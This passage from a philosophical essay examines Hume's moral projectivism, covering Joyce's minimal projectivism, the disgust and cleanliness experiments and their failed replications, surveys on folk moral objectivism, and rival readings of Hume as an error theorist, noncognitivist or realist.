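Stroud would object to an earlier step, since he doubts that Hume can explain even how we judge that a ball is round. Having something like a picture of a round ball before the mind, he argues, is not yet judging anything about it. If he is right, the sense impression has no subject and predicate to pass on to the feeling. Boehm replies that Hume would then be unable to explain any judgement about the world, which would be a much bigger problem than the one about spreading. That is true, but her solution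 therefore works only if Hume's general theory of judgement does.

Boehm's model also lacks a rule for which feelings mix with which sensations. Delight changes how the circle looks, but the pain of a burn does not seem to give the fire a new quality. A chemist, by contrast, can say which clear liquids will turn cloudy when mixed, and Hume offers a similar rule for grief and joy, where the outcome depends on the probabilities.

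The reader is a harder case, because she has only read about the factory owner and never seen him. Her thoughts about what he did are ideas, and Hume says that ideas do not blend. Boehm sketches a reply when she considers general thoughts, such as the thought that circles are beautiful. Once we have seen something as beautiful, we can copy the mixed impression to form an idea and group that idea with ideas of other beautiful things. On this account, a person could think about vice without feeling anything at that moment, if she had once seen something as vicious.

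Perhaps the reader's idea of vice began when she saw a big boy hit a small one. That scene looks nothing like the wage book, so she would still have to connect the two. Both involve something like taking advantage of a weaker person, which she has to understand and cannot simply see. Boehm calls her own answers about general thoughts schematic, and says that she set out to explain only our perception of beauty, vice and causes. Her model suits a person looking at a circle very well, but it suits moral judgement less well because Hume thought that we judge actions as signs of character, which nobody can see.

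### Turning the metaphor into a hypothesis

We can ask whether projection happens without knowing how it works, just as doctors could find out that smoking causes cancer before they knew how it did so. Joyce took this approach in *Is Moral Projectivism Empirically Tractable?* (2009). His "minimal projectivism" claims that we experience morality as an objective aspect of the world, and that this experience originates in an affective attitude, such as an emotion, and not in perception. Boehm objects that this describes the projectivist's strategy but leaves out the process. She is right, but psychologists can test a claim about causes more easily than one about the chemistry of impressions.

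Joyce gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism*. Jane sees two youths hurting a cat, hears it howl, and forms beliefs about what the youths intend. This makes her disapprove, which leads her to judge that their action is impermissible. She takes the impermissibility to be part of the situation, though she doesn't see it the way she sees that the cat is brown. Joyce stresses that this account is neutral about whether her judgement is true. Simon Blackburn combines it with his quasi-realism, but some moral realists could accept it too.

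Something is "objective" here if it does not depend on the mental states of the person experiencing it. Joyce treats this as relative to a point of view. If Sally is sad, her sadness depends on her mind, but for everyone else it is a fact to discover. To experience the cruelty as objectively wrong, Jane must experience its wrongness as independent of what she feels or thinks.

"Experience" also differs from belief. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. Joyce imagines a man who has learned in therapy that the spiders he meets are harmless. When he finds one in the bath, he cannot help thinking it is dangerous, though he no longer believes it. In the same way, Jane could experience the cruelty as objectively wrong and still deny that anything is objectively wrong. Joyce points out that Hume thought the senses could never show us that something is independent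 of us. If so, a Humean should probably look for the objectivity in what people find themselves supposing rather than in how things look.

Joyce does not think that every moral judgement needs an emotion behind it. A tired official can judge that a bribe was wrong and feel nothing. Joyce therefore suggests that a projectivist might claim that emotion is behind only a privileged class of judgements. Pölzler (2015) explains in *Further Problems with Projectivism* that if a person had never made any judgements of this class, we would doubt whether she had moral concepts at all. Similarly, I can call a film frightening on a friend's word, but if I had never been afraid of anything, you might wonder whether I knew what "frightening" meant. Joyce thinks that someone who has never felt guilt similarly lacks the concept of guilt, and that nobody can use moral concepts competently without grasping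 such emotions.

This makes projectivism easier to believe but less useful to its defenders. Some philosophers argue that since our emotions produce the appearance of moral facts, the appearance gives us no reason to believe in them. As Pölzler notes, that argument works only if projection produces all or most moral judgements. If it produces only a privileged few, the rest may have a better source.

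### What disgust does to moral judgement

Joyce once wrote that the evidence about what causes moral judgements, together with how they seem to us, "virtually adds up to a statement of moral projectivism". Much of the evidence that other writers cited for the power of emotion came from experiments on disgust. Simone Schnall and colleagues published one set in 2008. Some participants sat in a room sprayed with "fart spray" or recalled a physically disgusting experience, while others did neither. All then rated how wrong various actions were. Many writers took the results to show that disgust makes people judge more harshly.

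In the same year, Schnall, Benton and Harvey looked for the opposite effect in *With a Clean Conscience*. In their first experiment, some participants worked with words such as "pure" and "pristine" and others with neutral words. On a nine-point scale of wrongness, the first group rated the actions 4.98 on average and the second group 5.81. In the other experiment, participants watched a film clip involving a dirty toilet, and some then washed their hands. Those who washed gave an average rating of 4.73 on a seven-point scale, and those who did not gave 5.43.

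Pölzler shows that these effects are smaller than they sound. Cleanliness made a significant difference to judgements of only one of the six actions in the first experiment and two of the six in the second. Of the four experiments on disgust, only the first found a significant effect that did not depend on how aware participants were of their own bodies. Even there, the mild smell affected ratings of two of the four actions, the stronger smell oddly affected only one, and the average change was 0.6 on a seven-point scale. Schnall and her colleagues described their data more cautiously than many people who cited them.

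Disgust might also have changed the ratings without directly causing any moral judgement. It may have drawn participants' attention to unpleasant features of the actions, or participants may have noticed their disgust and inferred, perhaps unconsciously, that something was wrong with what they were reading about. Pölzler points out that the experiments cannot rule out either explanation.

Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, then repeated both cleanliness experiments with the original materials and found no evidence that cleanliness makes people more lenient. Their samples were large enough to have a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting effects of the original size. Schnall, in *Clean Data*, replied that most of the new participants had chosen such severe ratings that a difference between the groups could hardly show up. In her own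 data, the actions that drew fewer extreme ratings had shown larger effects.

Huang (2014), in *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?*, tried to defend the effect by proposing that words about cleanliness affect only people who are not paying close attention. An online study with 214 participants found more lenient judgements after such words among those who put little effort into the task. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as a success and a later attempt by Chaves and colleagues (2018) as uninformative, because their results did not differ significantly from either zero or the original finding. An effect that appears only when people put in little effort is a poor basis for a general theory of moral judgement.

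The evidence on disgust itself is no better. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled experiments on incidental disgust, which is disgust unrelated to the actions being judged. According to *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024), their meta-analysis found a small overall effect, which was no longer significantly different from zero after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out the rest. The 2024 paper still treats it as an open question whether incidental disgust affects moral judgement at all.

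Anger may matter more than disgust in judgements of immorality. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* (2015), anger was the emotion most strongly associated with these judgements, and disgust was only modestly associated with them once the researchers had allowed for anger. A second study suggested that people feel disgust mostly at signs of infection, even when someone is doing good, such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. When the researchers separated infection from immorality, the link between disgust and immorality largely disappeared. Ratings of the two were significantly associated for 5.5 per cent of participants, about as many as one would expect by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

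Hume describes moral disapproval as a response to someone's character, not just any discomfort, so he would not have expected a bad smell to make the factory owner seem more vicious. The disgust experiments test whether an unrelated feeling can influence a moral judgement. Jane might condemn the youths because she feels disapproval, even if no amount of fart spray would make her condemn them more. The failed replications therefore remove evidence that people had cited for projectivism but provide little evidence against it.

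Pölzler has a more direct argument from a brain-imaging study that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2001. Participants considered dilemmas in which someone causes harm either personally, such as by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it, or impersonally, such as by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill a man. The brain areas usually associated with emotion showed very little activity when participants considered the impersonal dilemmas. Pölzler argues that if people can make moral judgements with so little emotion, emotion cannot be the main cause of those judgements.

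Hume could answer that the feeling is one of his calm passions, and that a brain scan might not detect it, just as the person who has it does not notice it. But then it is hard to say what result would count against him. Joyce can explain the finding more easily, because he never claimed that emotion accompanies every judgement. He can say that people who weigh up impersonal dilemmas are using concepts they first acquired with the help of stronger feelings. To test this, psychologists would have to study how children learn moral concepts, or how people who lack the relevant emotions use them, since ratings that adults give in a single session are not much help.

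### Whether people take morality to be objective

Joyce also claims that we experience morality as objective. Experiments have not confirmed philosophers' long-held assumption that ordinary people are objectivists about morals. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) reports that some people in some circumstances give objectivist answers, while others give relativist ones.

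In one of the best-known studies, from 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked participants whether various moral statements, such as that it is bad to rob a bank to pay for a luxurious holiday, were true, false or matters of opinion. They also told participants that someone else disagreed with them and asked whether one of them had to be mistaken. People gave more objectivist answers about robbing the bank, or about opening fire on a crowded street, than about abortion or stem cell research.

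This pattern partly fits projectivism. Shooting into a crowd is the sort of personal harm that arouses strong emotion, and Pölzler agrees that Joyce's restricted version looks promising here. But people also agree about shooting into a crowd far more than about abortion. Goodwin and Darley later found that the more widely participants believed others shared a moral view, the more objective they took it to be. Perceived agreement might therefore explain the difference between the two kinds of case without any role for emotion.

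Pölzler uses the same research to attack the claim that emotion causes the experience of objectivity. He argues that even if emotions caused moral judgements, it would not follow that they make morality seem objective. A projectivist also has to assume that the same attitude produces both the judgement and the experience. If it did, people who hold a moral view more strongly should take it to be more objective. Goodwin and Darley found this in 2008 but not in their 2010 paper, and Jennifer Wright and colleagues did not find it in 2013.

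Pölzler also thinks that a factor other than emotion, people's openness to other moral views, affects how objective morality seems to them. When Goodwin and Darley asked participants why someone might disagree with them, more objectivist participants were often surprised and tended to think badly of the other person. One wrote that this person "obviously has no values". Less objectivist participants tried to make sense of the disagreement. In a 2014 study, Wright and colleagues found that more objectivist people were also less tolerant of someone who disagreed with them, as measured by questions such as whether they would be willing to help that person.

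Neither result shows whether the openness or the view about objectivity came first. Pölzler's argument about the order relies on a puzzle that Goodwin and Darley used in 2010. In a stack of five blocks, the second from the top is green and the fourth is not. Is a green block definitely on top of one that is not green?

The answer is yes. If the third block is green, it sits on the fourth, which is not. If the third block is not green, the second block, which is green, sits on top of it. Solving the puzzle requires following both possibilities, and the participants who could do this tended to be less objectivist about morals. Pölzler argues that this ability is a fairly stable trait, so a person's view of morality is unlikely to have produced it. Some third factor might explain both, but Goodwin and Darley found that several likely candidates, including how much people enjoy thinking, were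 unrelated to views about objectivity. Pölzler concludes that the ability to consider alternatives probably makes people less objectivist, and since this ability is a matter of reasoning, emotion cannot be the whole cause of their views about objectivity.

This conclusion is less damaging to projectivism than it looks, because Joyce's claim is about the immediate cause of the experience, and reasoning might work by changing the emotion. Someone who is good at imagining other points of view may feel less angry with a person who disagrees, and being less angry may make morality seem less objective to her. The puzzle results fit this explanation as well as they fit Pölzler's. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need to measure people's emotions while they answer the questions about objectivity.

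Pölzler makes a similar argument against Joyce's restricted version. Participants who scored higher on openness gave less objectivist answers even about robbing a bank, which presumably arouses emotion, so reasoning seems to affect the privileged judgements too. But a participant can read about a bank robbery on a questionnaire calmly, and may never have made the judgement while emotionally aroused. Pölzler says that the evidence is too limited to settle the matter, and that later findings may require him to revise his argument.

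According to Pölzler, several of these studies also confused two questions: whether moral statements are meant to describe facts, and whether there are any such facts. An error theorist would say yes to the first and no to the second. If you ask him whether it is a matter of opinion that robbing banks is wrong, he might well say no, because he thinks the statement is false. He would then look like a realist. Pölzler's *How to Measure Moral Realism* (2018) discusses ten worries of this general sort and recommends ways to deal with them.

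Pölzler and Wright (2020), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, then ran a survey designed to avoid such problems. They explained the main philosophical positions to participants and let them choose. About three-quarters favoured positions on which there are no objective moral truths. All the participants lived in the United States and some were students, who may be less objectivist than other people, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result is far from the objectivist majority that philosophers had expected.

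People's answers also depend on who is disagreeing with whom. Moss and colleagues (2025) list influences that earlier researchers had found, including the social distance between the people involved, how controversial the issue is, and whether participants are cooperating or competing. None of these seems to have much to do with whether a moral claim is objective, and some philosophers have concluded that ordinary judgements of objectivity are irrational. A projectivist might welcome these findings. If people call a moral claim objective because of how they relate to an opponent, then its apparent objectivity is explained by something about them rather than by a moral fact they have detected. But competing with someone is not an emotion, and Joyce's claim is specifically about emotions and similar attitudes.

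The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that most people believe in objective moral truths, and it remains unproven that emotion makes morality seem objective. If people generally do not take morality to be objective, the appearance that projectivists set out to explain is much less common than they thought.

They can still appeal to the difference between experience and belief. Joyce made this point about the studies available to him in 2009, which tested whether people believe that morality is objective, not whether they experience it that way. The later surveys have the same limitation. The reader may feel that cheating the workers was wrong in itself, whatever anybody thinks, and then tell a psychologist that it is all a matter of opinion. Her answer shows what she believes on reflection, but not how the owner's conduct struck her when she read about it.

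## Whether Hume thinks ordinary moral belief is mistaken

Much of Hume's reputation as a radical critic of morality depends on the claim that people who call an act vicious mistake a feature of their own minds for a feature of reality. If Hume believed this, he found a fault in every moral judgement, including the reader's judgement that it was wrong to cheat the workers. Scholars disagree about whether he did. Some think that on his account her judgement is a false belief, others that it is a true belief, and others that it is a feeling rather than a belief.

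Hume did not put the question in these terms. Joyce remarks in *Expressivism, motivation internalism, and Hume* that selective quotation can make Hume look like a noncognitivist, a moral sceptic or even a utilitarian, and that his position may be indeterminate in modern terms. Still, some readings explain more of what he wrote than others.

### A false belief or a confused one

Hume's essay "The Sceptic" (1742) gives further evidence, beyond his remark about gilding and staining, that he thought we make a mistake. He writes that nothing is valuable or hateful "in itself", and that these qualities come from the way human feeling is made. People think otherwise, he says, because the feeling is not "so turbulent and violent" that we notice it as separate from the object, and so we take the agreeable quality to be in the object. A burn hurts too much for anyone to think that the pain is in the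 fire, but the reader's disapproval is mild enough to overlook easily. However, the essay may not give quite his own view, because he wrote it in the voice of a sceptic, as he wrote others in the voices of a Stoic, an Epicurean and a Platonist.

John Mackie attributed error theory to Hume in a 1980 book. On his reading, Hume thought that moral judgements are false in the way that "there is a unicorn in the garden" is false. The sentence makes sense, but there are no unicorns. Mackie's example of projection was a fungus that disgusts us. We may come to think that foulness is a quality of the fungus itself, and he thought that we come to believe in wrongness in much the same way.

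Vogelmann (2018), in *Hume as an Error Theorist*, thinks that Hume found a stranger mistake. He derives it from Hume's theory of ideas:

1. An idea represents whatever we copied it from.
2. We copied our ideas of virtue and vice from feelings of approval and disapproval.
3. So these are ideas of feelings, and not of qualities that an action could have.
4. When the reader thinks that the owner's conduct is vicious, she applies the idea of a feeling to his conduct as if it were the idea of a quality.
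5. A feeling cannot be a quality of anyone's conduct, so her thought could not have been true, however the world had turned out.

Stroud objected that nobody thinks a murder has a feeling of disapproval, because the thought is nonsense. Vogelmann replies that Hume did regard moral beliefs as nonsense of this kind, and that he used projection to explain why we keep believing them without noticing that they make no sense. On this reading, calling conduct vicious is more like saying that the number seven is thirsty, which is nonsense, than like reporting a unicorn, which is intelligible but false.

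Vogelmann's argument may prove too much, because we also copy our idea of roundness from an impression. If an idea can represent only the impression it came from, then anyone who thinks a ball is round applies the idea of an impression to a ball, and that thought is nonsense too. Vogelmann concedes in a note that this may be so, and answers that Hume was not aware of the difficulty. That is a fair answer about what Hume believed, but it means that Hume's claim that moral belief is mistaken is only as credible as his theory of ideas.

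The passage that fits an error theory worst is at the beginning of the second *Enquiry*, where Hume ranks people who deny "the reality of moral distinctions" among "disingenuous disputants". He advises us to leave them alone until they get bored and come over to common sense. An error theorist seems to be such a person. Vogelmann suggests that Hume meant someone who claims not to make moral distinctions, and to see no difference between the noblest person and the vilest. This is plausible, because Hume goes on to say that even a very insensitive man must often be touched by images of right and wrong, and an error theorist can be touched by them as much as anyone.

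### Whose mistake it is

Even if Hume found an error, the reader who said that it was wrong to cheat the workers may not have made it. Perhaps only Clarke was mistaken, in saying that wrongness is an eternal unfitness that any rational being could perceive. When Hume complains of "obscurity and error" about necessity, he adds that we are "led astray by a false philosophy", and most people who watch a game of billiards have no philosophy of causes.

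On the other hand, when Hume describes the mind's propensity to spread itself on objects, he seems to mean everyone's mind. His sceptic expects "negligent thinkers" to have trouble seeing that beauty belongs to the sentiment, and he seems to have the general public in mind more than Clarke.

The best evidence that Hume doesn't think ordinary speakers are mistaken is his statement that when we call an action vicious, we mean only that our nature makes us feel blame when we contemplate it. If that is all speakers mean, they are not attributing to the action anything it lacks. Vogelmann answers that Hume is describing the proper use of the idea of vice, which is in thoughts about what causes the feeling. But Hume's wording, "you mean nothing, but", seems to describe what people do mean rather than what they ought to mean.

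Olson (2018) points out in *Humes sentimentalism* that Hume takes it for granted that people have moral knowledge, since he asks whether we know moral distinctions by argument or by feeling. Nobody can know something false, so this suggests that Hume does not think ordinary moral belief is wholly mistaken.

Hume could have held both that ordinary moral thought contains an error and that people have moral knowledge, if he was describing how they usually picture vice and working out what they could truthfully say about it. Hume's reader would then be like someone who thinks that the sun travels round the earth. She is wrong about what happens at sunset but right when she says that the sun will set at eight, and she can keep saying it after she learns some astronomy.

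### Feeling in place of belief

Other passages suggest that the reader has no belief about vice that could be mistaken. To have a sense of virtue, Hume writes, is "nothing but to feel a satisfaction of a particular kind", and this feeling "constitutes our praise or admiration". He thought feelings represent nothing, so they cannot misrepresent anything. Antony Flew (1963) and Simon Blackburn (1984) read Hume as a noncognitivist. Pigden writes in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?* that for roughly two hundred years before that, people had regarded Hume as a dissident disciple of Hutcheson, who thought that some moral judgements are literally true.

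Noncognitivists usually rely on Hume's influence argument. Moral judgements move us to act and reason alone does not, so they conclude that moral judgements are not beliefs. This follows only if every belief comes from reason. Olson points out that Hume cannot have thought so, since my belief that I am hungry comes from a sensation, not from reasoning. Vogelmann adds that, for Hume, even some beliefs we reach by reasoning can move us, such as the belief that something will hurt. To explain how Hume could still call reason inert, he borrows Rachel Cohon's suggestion that the process of reasoning produces only beliefs, although a belief may then produce a desire by some other process. The influence argument therefore shows at most that we do not arrive at moral judgements by reasoning. They could still be beliefs we get directly from our feelings.

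Chamberlain, in *Hume's emotivist theory of moral judgements*, accepts that the usual argument fails and finds another in Hume's account of the passions. It goes roughly like this:

1. As soon as we think of a useful or agreeable trait of character, we feel approval, and as soon as we think of a harmful or disagreeable one, we feel disapproval.
2. A belief that a trait is virtuous could only be a fainter copy of the approval it causes.
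3. Nobody can have a feeling and a fainter copy of the same feeling at the same time.
4. So whenever we might form a moral belief, we already have the feeling, and the feeling is our judgement.

Chamberlain tests this on an example from Don Garrett, who thinks that Hume allows moral beliefs. Garrett says that someone who reads about Mother Teresa in the *New York Times* could infer that she is virtuous, much as someone could infer from a friend's report that a box is red. Chamberlain replies that the cases differ because a report that someone helps the poor makes you approve of her, so you have nothing left to infer, whereas a report about a red box does not make you see red. Blackburn had noticed a similar difference. If you set aside your own interests when you judge a person, you get a new feeling about her, but if you allow for bad lighting when you judge the colour of a box, you do not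 get a second colour experience.

This account fits the reader, who never met the factory owner, better than a theory that requires her to see something. Chamberlain also has good evidence for the first step. Hume says that something weaker than belief can trigger moral feelings, which is why we approve of a good man in a dungeon who can help nobody.

The third step is much weaker, and Chamberlain admits that Hume never states it. Chamberlain argues that an impression leaves no room for doubt while a belief always leaves some, so anyone who had both would be certain and uncertain of the same thing. But the reader might be certain of one thing, that she disapproves now, and merely believe another, that conduct like the owner's generally makes people disapprove. Chamberlain's conclusion is also hard to accept. He imagines coming to approve of silence, as some monks do, and says that on Hume's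 theory he would then be unable to believe that silence is a virtue. He grants that readers today may find this startling.

Hume also mentions a moral judgement made without any moral feeling. He says we seldom fail to "think an enemy vicious", because we confuse our hostility to someone who opposes our interests with disapproval of his character. Vogelmann argues that this judgement must be a belief. It cannot consist in moral disapproval, because a man who makes this mistake feels none, or in hostility, because a more careful person could feel the same hostility and still respect the enemy. Chamberlain might reply that the man only takes himself to be judging morally, but Hume's wording counts against this.

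Olson thinks many people read Hume as a noncognitivist because they confuse different questions. As a sentimentalist, Hume thought we distinguish virtue from vice by feeling. This leaves open what state of mind a person is in once she has made the distinction, and what she does when she puts it into words. Someone could think moral judgements are feelings but that "torture is wrong" reports the speaker's feeling, in which case the sentence would be true or false. Hume and his contemporaries said very little about the meaning of moral sentences. Olson also cites the second *Enquiry*, where Hume defines virtue as whatever mental quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". A person can be right or wrong about whether a quality gives spectators this sentiment.

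### Reasoning about lying and little brothers

Noncognitivists face a difficulty that Hume never considered. The British philosopher Peter Geach raised it in the 1960s and credited the idea behind it to the German logician Gottlob Frege, so philosophers call it the Frege-Geach problem. Consider this argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to lie is wrong.

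Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. But suppose "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying. A person who asserts the first premise then disapproves of lying, but a person who asserts the second may not. She might think lying is harmless and still agree that if it is wrong, so is getting someone else to lie. "Lying is wrong" therefore seems to mean something different in each premise, and if it does, the conclusion doesn't follow.

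Blackburn tried to solve the problem in 1984 as part of his quasi-realism. He proposed that someone who asserts the second line expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying but not of getting your brother to lie. If she accepts the first two lines and rejects the third, she has the combination she disapproves of.

Critics objected that this is the wrong kind of fault. Someone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion contradicts himself, while a man who despises hypocrites and is one himself only falls short of his own standards. Blackburn later suggested that accepting the second premise commits you either to stop disapproving of lying or to start disapproving of getting your brother to do it. This comes closer to a logical inconsistency, since a person who does neither breaks a commitment she still holds. But Chamberlain thinks it unclear whether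 Blackburn or any other noncognitivist has solved the problem.

Hume's theory of ideas does not solve this problem. Chamberlain allows that we can have an idea of approval without believing it, as when we imagine approving of silence. On Hume's theory, ideas differ from feelings only in being fainter, so the first line might express disapproval and the second contain a faint copy of it. But an idea of disapproval is about disapproval, so the second line would then mean that if I disapprove of lying, I disapprove of getting my brother to lie. That is a claim about my psychology. I could reject it because I know I am inconsistent, and still accept the second line as a claim about lying.

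The rest of quasi-realism concerns truth and objectivity. Most people think that kicking dogs would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Blackburn treats this as another moral judgement, although it sounds like something only a realist could say. A person who says it expresses disapproval of kicking dogs, even in a world where everybody approves of it. On his account, projection explains how we come to talk of moral truth, but the talk contains no mistake. He asked Mackie what we would do differently if we removed the error from morality, a question any error theorist has to answer. If people would go on condemning cruelty, giving reasons and correcting one another, it is hard to see where the error was.

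Mackie can reply that people would stop believing in wrongness that exists regardless of what anyone feels. Blackburn's question shows that we cannot detect the error merely by observing that people argue about morals as if there were something to get right, but it does not show that nobody believes in such wrongness.

### Describing the feeling

A projectivist who explains wrongness by disapproval has to say what disapproval is. The philosopher John McDowell argued in a 1987 lecture that this is harder than it looks, using comedy as an example. Someone might say that a joke seems funny because we project a response onto it. That response has to be amusement rather than just an inclination to laugh, because people also laugh when they are embarrassed. But being amused by something seems to involve finding it funny, which is what the projectivist was trying to explain.

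The same may be true of wrongness. The reader dislikes what the owner did, but people also dislike wet weather and bad singing. If her dislike is moral because she thinks the owner acted wrongly, she needs the concept of wrongness before she can have the feeling. McDowell thought that we may be unable to understand either the concept or the feeling without the other, so that neither comes first. In that case, we cannot have made the concept out of the feeling.

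Blackburn replied that we can describe an attitude by the part it plays in a person's life. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he imagines someone who dislikes an action, then becomes angry with people who do it, then wants others to share that anger, and then becomes hostile to those who do not. At some point the dislike has become moral disapproval, and we can describe the whole process without mentioning wrongness.

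Some football supporters fit much of Blackburn's description of a moral attitude. They are angry with people who support the rival club, expect their friends to be angry too, and turn on any friend who isn't. Yet they may not think it is morally wrong to support the other club. McDowell could say that Blackburn's description leaves out this thought of moral wrongness.

Hume can rule out the supporters because he describes the feeling by its cause. We feel moral approval or disapproval when we consider a character "in general, without reference to our particular interest", and nobody hates a rival club from that standpoint. The description does not use the concept of vice, so it avoids McDowell's circle. But it may cover too much, since someone can also admire a stranger's wit without any interest of her own. Hume was content to count wit among the virtues, but anyone who thinks moral approval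 is more specific will feel that Hume has not yet described it.

### Judgements that can be true

If vice is a power to make people disapprove, the reader can be right that the owner is vicious. Pigden thinks Hume took this view from Hutcheson. In a paragraph he later cut from the first *Enquiry*, Hume credits Hutcheson with showing that morality is relative to the sentiment or "mental Taste" of each kind of being, as sweet and bitter are. Pigden points out that we do not take "this fire is hot" to express a mere attitude, even if heat depends on how we feel it, and asks why "this action is right" should be different.

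The comparison with colour also allows for mistaken moral judgements. Someone wearing blue-tinted glasses may be wrong about the colour of a rose, and a spectator who is partial or has false beliefs may likewise be wrong about a person's character. If the owner's friend thinks only out of friendship that the owner behaved well, he is mistaken about how the conduct would strike someone without that bias.

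Vogelmann objects that beliefs about powers are beliefs about causes, and Hume says that we discover causes by reason. If the reader believed only that the owner's conduct tends to arouse disapproval, she could have discovered this by reason, but Hume argues at length that we do not discover vice by reason. Hume also says that we do not *infer* that a character is virtuous from the fact that it pleases us.

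Shaw, who defends the view that vice is a power, agrees with Stroud that a moral judgement must involve more than a conclusion that leaves us unmoved. He imagines a psychopath who reasons perfectly well but has badly disturbed emotions. This person could establish that a killing was deliberate and caused great suffering, and could also learn, by watching other people, that killings arouse disapproval. If he can know that and remain unmoved, then knowing about this power is not enough for moral judgement either.

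Olson's version does better here because it gives feeling a role that reason cannot fill. On his account, a person can believe that generosity is a virtue because it pleases anyone who considers it from the general point of view, but her belief must rest on approval she has herself felt from that point of view. She can then reason that similar characters will please similar spectators. The psychopath, who has never felt this approval, would lack the basis for the belief.

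Cohon offers a more ingenious solution, which Vogelmann sets out at length. She agrees with him that we copy our ideas of virtue and vice from feelings, but she denies that common moral beliefs are therefore false. When the reader calls the owner's conduct vicious, she says it has "that property, whatever it is, that I sense when I disapprove". The property may be a tendency to cause disapproval in well-informed people, though the reader need not think of it that way. Similarly, people talked truthfully about water for thousands of years before anybody knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen.

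Cohon can explain why Hume says both that we feel virtue without inferring it and that vice is not in the object. On her reading, we sense the property directly, but it is a relation between the act and ourselves, so we will not find it by examining the act alone. She can even explain the "new creation" that Hume attributes to taste, since a relation to human feeling exists only once there are human beings to feel.

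Vogelmann thinks that Hume's theory of ideas rules this out. He compares the belief that Nero's cruelty causes disapproval in us with the belief that Nero's cruelty is vicious. In the first belief, the idea copied from disapproval stands for the feeling. Cohon needs the same idea to stand for a property in the second, but Hume thought that a simple idea represents whatever we copied it from, and never suggested that it could represent something else when combined with other ideas. This is a serious objection to Cohon's reading, but it relies on the same rule that threatens to make the belief that a ball is round nonsensical. If Hume had some way to let an idea of roundness apply to a ball, he might have used it to let an idea of vice apply to Nero.

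Chamberlain objects to Cohon on different grounds, arguing that Hume does not let us form beliefs directly from impressions, since the vivid copies that impressions leave behind are memories. But as Pigden points out, Hume also writes, of the senses and memory, that to believe is "to feel an immediate impression of the senses". This makes it hard to maintain that, for Hume, every belief has to come from reasoning.

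David Norton goes further than Cohon and calls Hume a moral realist. In *Hume's Moral Ontology*, he maintains that Hume distinguished vice from disapproval, and that moral qualities are the "objective correlates of sentiments". He cautions that this phrase does not mean that virtue is a physical object or exists in some realm beyond nature, and he insists that "realist" be understood in its eighteenth-century setting.

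How much realism this amounts to depends on what the correlates are. If they are the useful and agreeable qualities of a person's character, then the owner's dishonesty would do harm whether or not anybody disapproved. Bohlin (2014), in *Effects on the Mind as Objects of Reasoning*, notes that Hume treats it as a plain matter of fact which traits have such effects. But Hume defines virtue by the approval of a spectator, not by usefulness. Chamberlain observes that we can conceive of a useless and disagreeable virtue by imagining that people approved of it. So Hume can be a realist about the harm the owner does, but this is not moral realism in the strong sense that separates him from Clarke, because whether the dishonesty is a vice still depends on how people respond to it.

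In his 2007 book, Peter Kail examines how Hume's talk of projection could fit with realism. His notion of explanatory projection helps because explaining what caused a belief does not show that the belief is false. A child may think somebody is in the garden only because she is frightened, and somebody may still be there. Hume could therefore trace our belief in causal powers to a habit of mind and still think that such powers exist. He could in principle do the same for morals. But according to Vogelmann, Kail thinks that moral judgements ascribe to things a value that does not depend on their use for anything else, and that Hume had independent reasons to deny that anything has such value. If Kail is right, projection explains how the false belief arises, and those independent reasons show that it is false.

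### How serious the mistake would be

We need not read Hume as thinking that all ordinary moral belief is mistaken. His essay "The Sceptic" and his remarks about spreading and gilding support that reading, but his definition of virtue and his account of what we mean by "vicious" count against it. More of what he wrote fits the view that people easily misunderstand what vice is but can still tell correctly who is vicious.

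Lillehammer, in *Projection, Indeterminacy and Moral Skepticism*, distinguishes a harmless kind of projection from a faulty one. A vindictive man who mistakes his own hostility for his victim's makes an error with ugly consequences, but someone whose judgement tacitly refers to how people respond makes no error. Lillehammer thinks that the faulty kind affects only some moral judgements, and that we can often discover it by checking the facts.

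If vice is a power to arouse disapproval, as Pigden and Shaw think, or a property that we sense when we disapprove, as Cohon thinks, then only the faulty kind of projection needs correcting. The man who takes his enemy for a villain is wrong, and so is Clarke, but the reader can be right about the factory owner. Norton's realism has the same result. On Blackburn's view, the reader has made no mistake either, provided he can explain how we reason with moral judgements. Chamberlain's Hume does find a widespread mistake, but it is about our own minds. Moral feelings are so calm that we generally take them for beliefs. The reader could learn this about herself without having to change her opinion of the owner.

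On Mackie's reading, by contrast, her judgement is false, and so is every other judgement that an act is wrong. On Vogelmann's harsher reading, such a judgement could never have been true. But he also makes the mistake less particular to morality, because his Hume finds the same confusion in the belief that one billiard ball *had* to move when another struck it. An error this widespread may be very deep, but it gives us no special reason to distrust our moral judgements.

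## What Hume leaves standing in morality

After comparing vice and virtue with colours, Hume calls his discovery about vice a considerable advance in theory that has "little or no influence on practice". The physicists' doctrine about colour had likewise not changed how people chose cloth. Nothing is more real to us than our own pleasure and uneasiness, he says, and if these favour virtue, we need nothing more to regulate our conduct.

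In the next paragraph Hume seems to say the opposite. He complains that writers on morals reason for a while about what is the case and then, without explanation, start saying what ought to be. He thinks that noticing this "wou'd subvert all the vulgar systems of morality". But these systems are theories that derive vice from reason or from relations between objects, and someone can give up such a theory and still keep her promises.

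Hume returns to the comparison in a note to "The Sceptic", where he asks whether anyone would think less of dyers or painters if colours existed only in the eye. He says that placing virtue and vice in our feelings makes them no less real than colours. He adds that people's senses and feelings are uniform enough for all these qualities to be reasoned about and to influence life greatly. Although the essay is in the voice of a sceptic, the note repeats the *Treatise* so closely that it probably gives Hume's own view.

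### Whether the comparison with colour helps

Hume reassures us that morality, like colour, can still guide us in practice even though it depends on the observer. But a dyer keeps his customers because nearly all of them see the same red. If half of them saw green, learning that colour depends on the eye would not help them. People disagree about the death penalty far more than about the colour of a tomato, so Hume's reassurance may work less well for morality than for colour.

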